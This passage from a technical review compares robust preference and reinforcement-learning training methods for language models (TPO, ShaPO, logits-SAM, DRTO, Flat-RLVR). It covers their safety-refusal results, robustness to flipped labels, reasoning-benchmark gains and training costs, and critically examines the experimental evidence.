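|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, preferences only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO, complete | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

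Nearly all of the benefit under the combined shift came from perturbing the prompts. Group weighting, which includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case, barely helped even when only the mix of groups changed, perhaps because automatic clusters are a poor substitute for real groups of users.

The gains also depend on the model. Averaged over the four shifts, TPO raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points for this model, 3.3 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 for a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.7 for a Llama model with 3 billion. On the smaller Llama model, WDPO scored 81.2% under all three shifts combined, compared with 82.6% for DPO. Results varied by up to about three points between runs, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

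Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in TPO's estimate of the best parameters. The bound shrinks roughly as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples from that group. The proof again uses a simplified model, but the result fits the earlier finding that robust training can't do much with a handful of examples.

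They also reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels. rDPO, a method designed for random errors, did best when the reversals were random, while TPO did best at high error rates when the reversals were chosen to do more damage. None of these tests measured refusals of harmful requests, so TPO's benefit for safety is still a conjecture.

### ShaPO perturbs the weights linked to safety

The sharpness methods have more direct safety evidence. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply SAM to only a small part of the model. They argue that flattening the loss in every direction restricts weights unrelated to safety and may make the model less able to adapt to new subjects.

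To find the relevant weights, they train a linear classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the activity in the model's last layer. They then select the 1% of internal units whose output best matches the direction the classifier learned. Their method, ShaPO, limits SAM's uphill move to these units' weights but still updates the whole model. It uses this modified SAM step at every fifth step and trains normally in between.

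The token-level version uses DPO or a related loss. The reward-level version replaces the rater's choice with a probability calculated from a separate reward model's scores.

Yang and colleagues trained on about 30,000 safety comparisons and tested on four other collections of harmful requests. Two automatic judges classified the responses. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average share of unsafe responses was 22.9% with DPO and 0.7% with reward-level ShaPO.

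That comparison greatly overstates the perturbation's effect. The version of ShaPO with the 0.7% result matches one built on Dr.DPO, a method for noisy preference data, and Dr.DPO alone had already reduced the share to 2.1%. The paper's ablations separate the effects of the components. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge rated unsafe on the four unfamiliar collections.

| Training | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
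|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8 | 16.9 |
| DPO with perturbation | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| DPO with reward model | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| DPO with reward model and perturbation | 16.0 | 6.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Dr.DPO with reward model and perturbation | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The perturbation improved results by one to three points every time, whereas changing the loss from DPO to Dr.DPO gained 25 points on the first judge's figures. The case for selecting particular units is weaker still, since perturbing every weight gave 26.8% and 15.1%, within about a point of the selective version. Perturbing randomly chosen units gave almost no benefit.

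On requests like those in training, perturbing the selected weights made little difference. The first judge classified 27.3% of responses as unsafe, compared with 26.6% for DPO. The perturbation therefore seems to help mainly with unfamiliar requests, as its designers hoped.

A model could also score 0% by refusing every request. The main results measure only safety, so they don't show whether some of these models also refuse harmless requests.

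### Safety training with wrong labels

Yang and colleagues also reversed up to 40% of the training labels and tested on clean data. Reward-level ShaPO did best at every error rate, but the test was hardly a fair one. Its reward model had already learned from the uncorrupted version of the safety dataset. In addition, the reward-level loss, as the paper writes it, doesn't depend on the labels at all. Swapping the two responses changes the target from $t$ to $1-t$ and the model's prediction from $p$ to $1-p$, which leaves the loss

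$$-\left[t\ln p+(1-t)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

exactly as it was. A method that ignores the labels cannot suffer when they are wrong.

The results for token-level ShaPO are more informative because it does learn from the corrupted labels. In tests on two models with about 3 billion parameters, a language-model judge preferred responses from the ShaPO-trained versions more often than those from versions trained with DPO or the other robust methods, at every error rate. This agrees with the earlier image results, in which SAM was more accurate than ordinary training when 20% of the labels were wrong.

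Conservative DPO (cDPO), another method for noisy labels, gave unsafe responses more often than DPO in the tests on unfamiliar requests. On the Llama model, the averages were 30.7% for cDPO and 22.9% for DPO. cDPO's loss has the same form as TPO's preference component whenever the margin is positive. Limiting a model's confidence in its raters' labels may therefore weaken refusals when most of the labels are right. However, the two papers may have used different settings, and there are no safety results for TPO.

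### SAM in the output layer

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) address what they call the squeezing effect, in which DPO can make the preferred response less likely. Suppose a model gives three possible responses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and raters prefer the second and reject the third. One gradient step of size 1 against the third response changes the probabilities to 83%, 14% and 2%. The response the model already favoured gains probability, while both the rejected response and the preferred one lose it.

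The other half of the DPO update raises the preferred response's probability and can outweigh this drop, but researchers have often observed that it doesn't. When it doesn't and the preferred response is a refusal, DPO can make a model less safe. Luo and colleagues trace the drop to directions in which the loss function curves steeply. SAM counteracts it by adding a correction that grows with the curvature. Their proof treats everything below the output layer as fixed.

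This analysis led to logits-SAM, which perturbs only the output layer. That layer holds 4.6% of the weights in one model and 1.8% in another. Logits-SAM calculates the perturbation from numbers already available, which saves computation by avoiding SAM's second full pass through the network.

The safety test gave a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters harmful requests from the SorryBench collection. The original model refused 72.3% of them. DPO lowered this to 70.8%, and DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. Removing the half of the training comparisons most likely to cause squeezing raised the refusal rate to 78.5% on its own and to 87.7% with logits-SAM.

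All of these percentages are multiples of 1/65, so the test set probably contained 65 requests. If so, logits-SAM added three refusals to DPO's total and six to the filtering method's. The training requests also came from SorryBench, so the experiment did not test a shift to a new domain.

On ordinary conversations, the judge preferred responses from DPO with logits-SAM to those the raters chose 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for DPO alone. The radius needs careful tuning, because only one of the four tested gave a higher win rate than DPO against the model before preference training.

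### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Several recent methods apply DRO or SAM to reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their results show that these techniques work in reinforcement learning, but higher reasoning scores are not evidence of protection against rare harmful inputs. A model can get better at difficult algebra problems without changing how it responds to unusual harmful requests.

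The usual baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds Group DRO to GRPO, grouping problems by how often the model has recently solved them. The groups need no human labels, and problems change group as the model improves.

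One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other keeps the average number of answers per problem at four but assigns more of them to groups whose results vary more. In theory, the best number of answers per problem in each group is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. For two equally common groups with variances of 1 and 9, this means two and six answers respectively, which reduces the average variance of the estimates by a fifth.

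Panaganti and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight answers was right. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 50.7%, 56.3% and 62.0% when trained with GRPO. Reweighting raised these scores by 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 points, and reallocating answers did about as well. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are probably a little optimistic.

Most of the extra weight went to groups 6 to 8, which the paper defines as problems with an estimated success rate of 60% to 90% over eight answers, rather than to problems the model always failed. This makes sense for learning, because if every answer to a problem is wrong, none is better than average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. But the method may therefore neglect the inputs on which a model fails every time, which are the main concern for safety.

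Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO within each answer. Their method, DRTO, splits an answer into up to eight spans, mostly at words where the model's uncertainty was high, and gives more weight to spans with a high loss. The uncertainty set is a KL or chi-squared ball around the spans' original weights. In the experiments, the chi-squared loss was in effect the mean of the span losses plus about a third of their standard deviation.

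Adding the chi-squared version of DRO to training raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 18.0% to 22.4%. Adding the KL version raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8% to 40.5%, but plain supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.5%. The two gains come from different base models, each trained once.

Two of DRTO's tests change the wording. The chi-squared version beat the baseline on school arithmetic by 5.1 points when an instruction to reason step by step was added, but by only 0.8 points when the problems were translated into Spanish. Jin and colleagues describe defences against adversarial prompts as a separate line of work and offer no guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

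*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) uses SAM against a different side effect of reinforcement learning. The training makes a model's first answer more accurate but its answers less varied, so unusual correct solutions disappear. Kim and colleagues add a SAM step at every fifth or tenth update and adjust its radius to the difficulty of the problems.

This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points across three baseline algorithms and two small models. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same. The confidence intervals for individual comparisons mostly overlap, but the average rose in all six.

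Repeated attempts work against safety, because a model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one in 256 independent attempts. Preserving unusual responses could raise or lower this risk, depending on which ones remain. The experiments covered only mathematics and code.

### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training prepares a language model for people who deliberately search for wording that gets past its refusals. Group DRO prepares a model for a change in the mix of ordinary users, and SAM prepares it for changes to its weights, so neither trains directly against such attacks.

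The inner maximisation is harder for text than for images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. A search over real wordings therefore has to try many candidates and run the model on each. Training on continuous perturbations takes less compute because it alters the embeddings, which can change gradually, so the search can follow the gradient as PGD does. But an altered embedding may not correspond to any real sentence, and resistance to such changes may not carry over to new wording.

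TPO's prompt step is adversarial training of this kind, adapted from earlier work on language models. The Qwen results therefore provide a limited direct comparison, in which perturbing embeddings beat group weighting under every shift. That comparison covered synonyms and changed preferences but not attempts to break refusals. The main experiments on ShaPO, logits-SAM and the reasoning methods don't include an adversarially trained model, so an engineer can't use them to judge which approach protects refusals better.

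ShaPO's tests come closest to the missing comparison, because one of the four collections, HarmBench, contains prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. According to the first judge, the Llama model gave unsafe responses to 41% of these prompts with DPO, 2% with Dr.DPO and 0.5% with either version of ShaPO. Judging by these percentages, there were probably 200 prompts, so Dr.DPO and ShaPO differ by only three responses. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the trained model would be a much harder test.

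The next table compares the extra training time. The TPO figures are for a model with 1 billion parameters on two processors.

| Method | What the worst case changes | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| TPO, groups only | The mix of groups | 3.5 minutes |
| TPO, groups and prompts | The mix of groups and the prompt embeddings | 13.8 minutes |
| Token-level ShaPO | Weights linked to safety | 31% to 93% |
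| Logits-SAM | Weights in the output layer | 2% to 3% |
| DRTO | The weight of each part of an answer | 16% to 17% |
| Flat-RLVR | All the model's weights, at every fifth or tenth step | Under 1% |

Perturbing the embeddings accounts for about 10 of TPO's extra minutes, three times as many as group weighting.

Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ShaPO took 89 minutes instead of 46, even though ShaPO uses the perturbation only at every fifth step. This may be because the algorithm as printed calculates the perturbation at every step. Flat-RLVR adds almost no training time because most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers. In one test, a step with SAM took 90.6 seconds and an ordinary step took 90.2.

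Robust training seems to reduce ordinary ability only slightly where researchers measured it. TPO matched or slightly beat DPO on most of six general benchmarks, and DRTO stayed within half a point of its baseline on problems like those in its training set.
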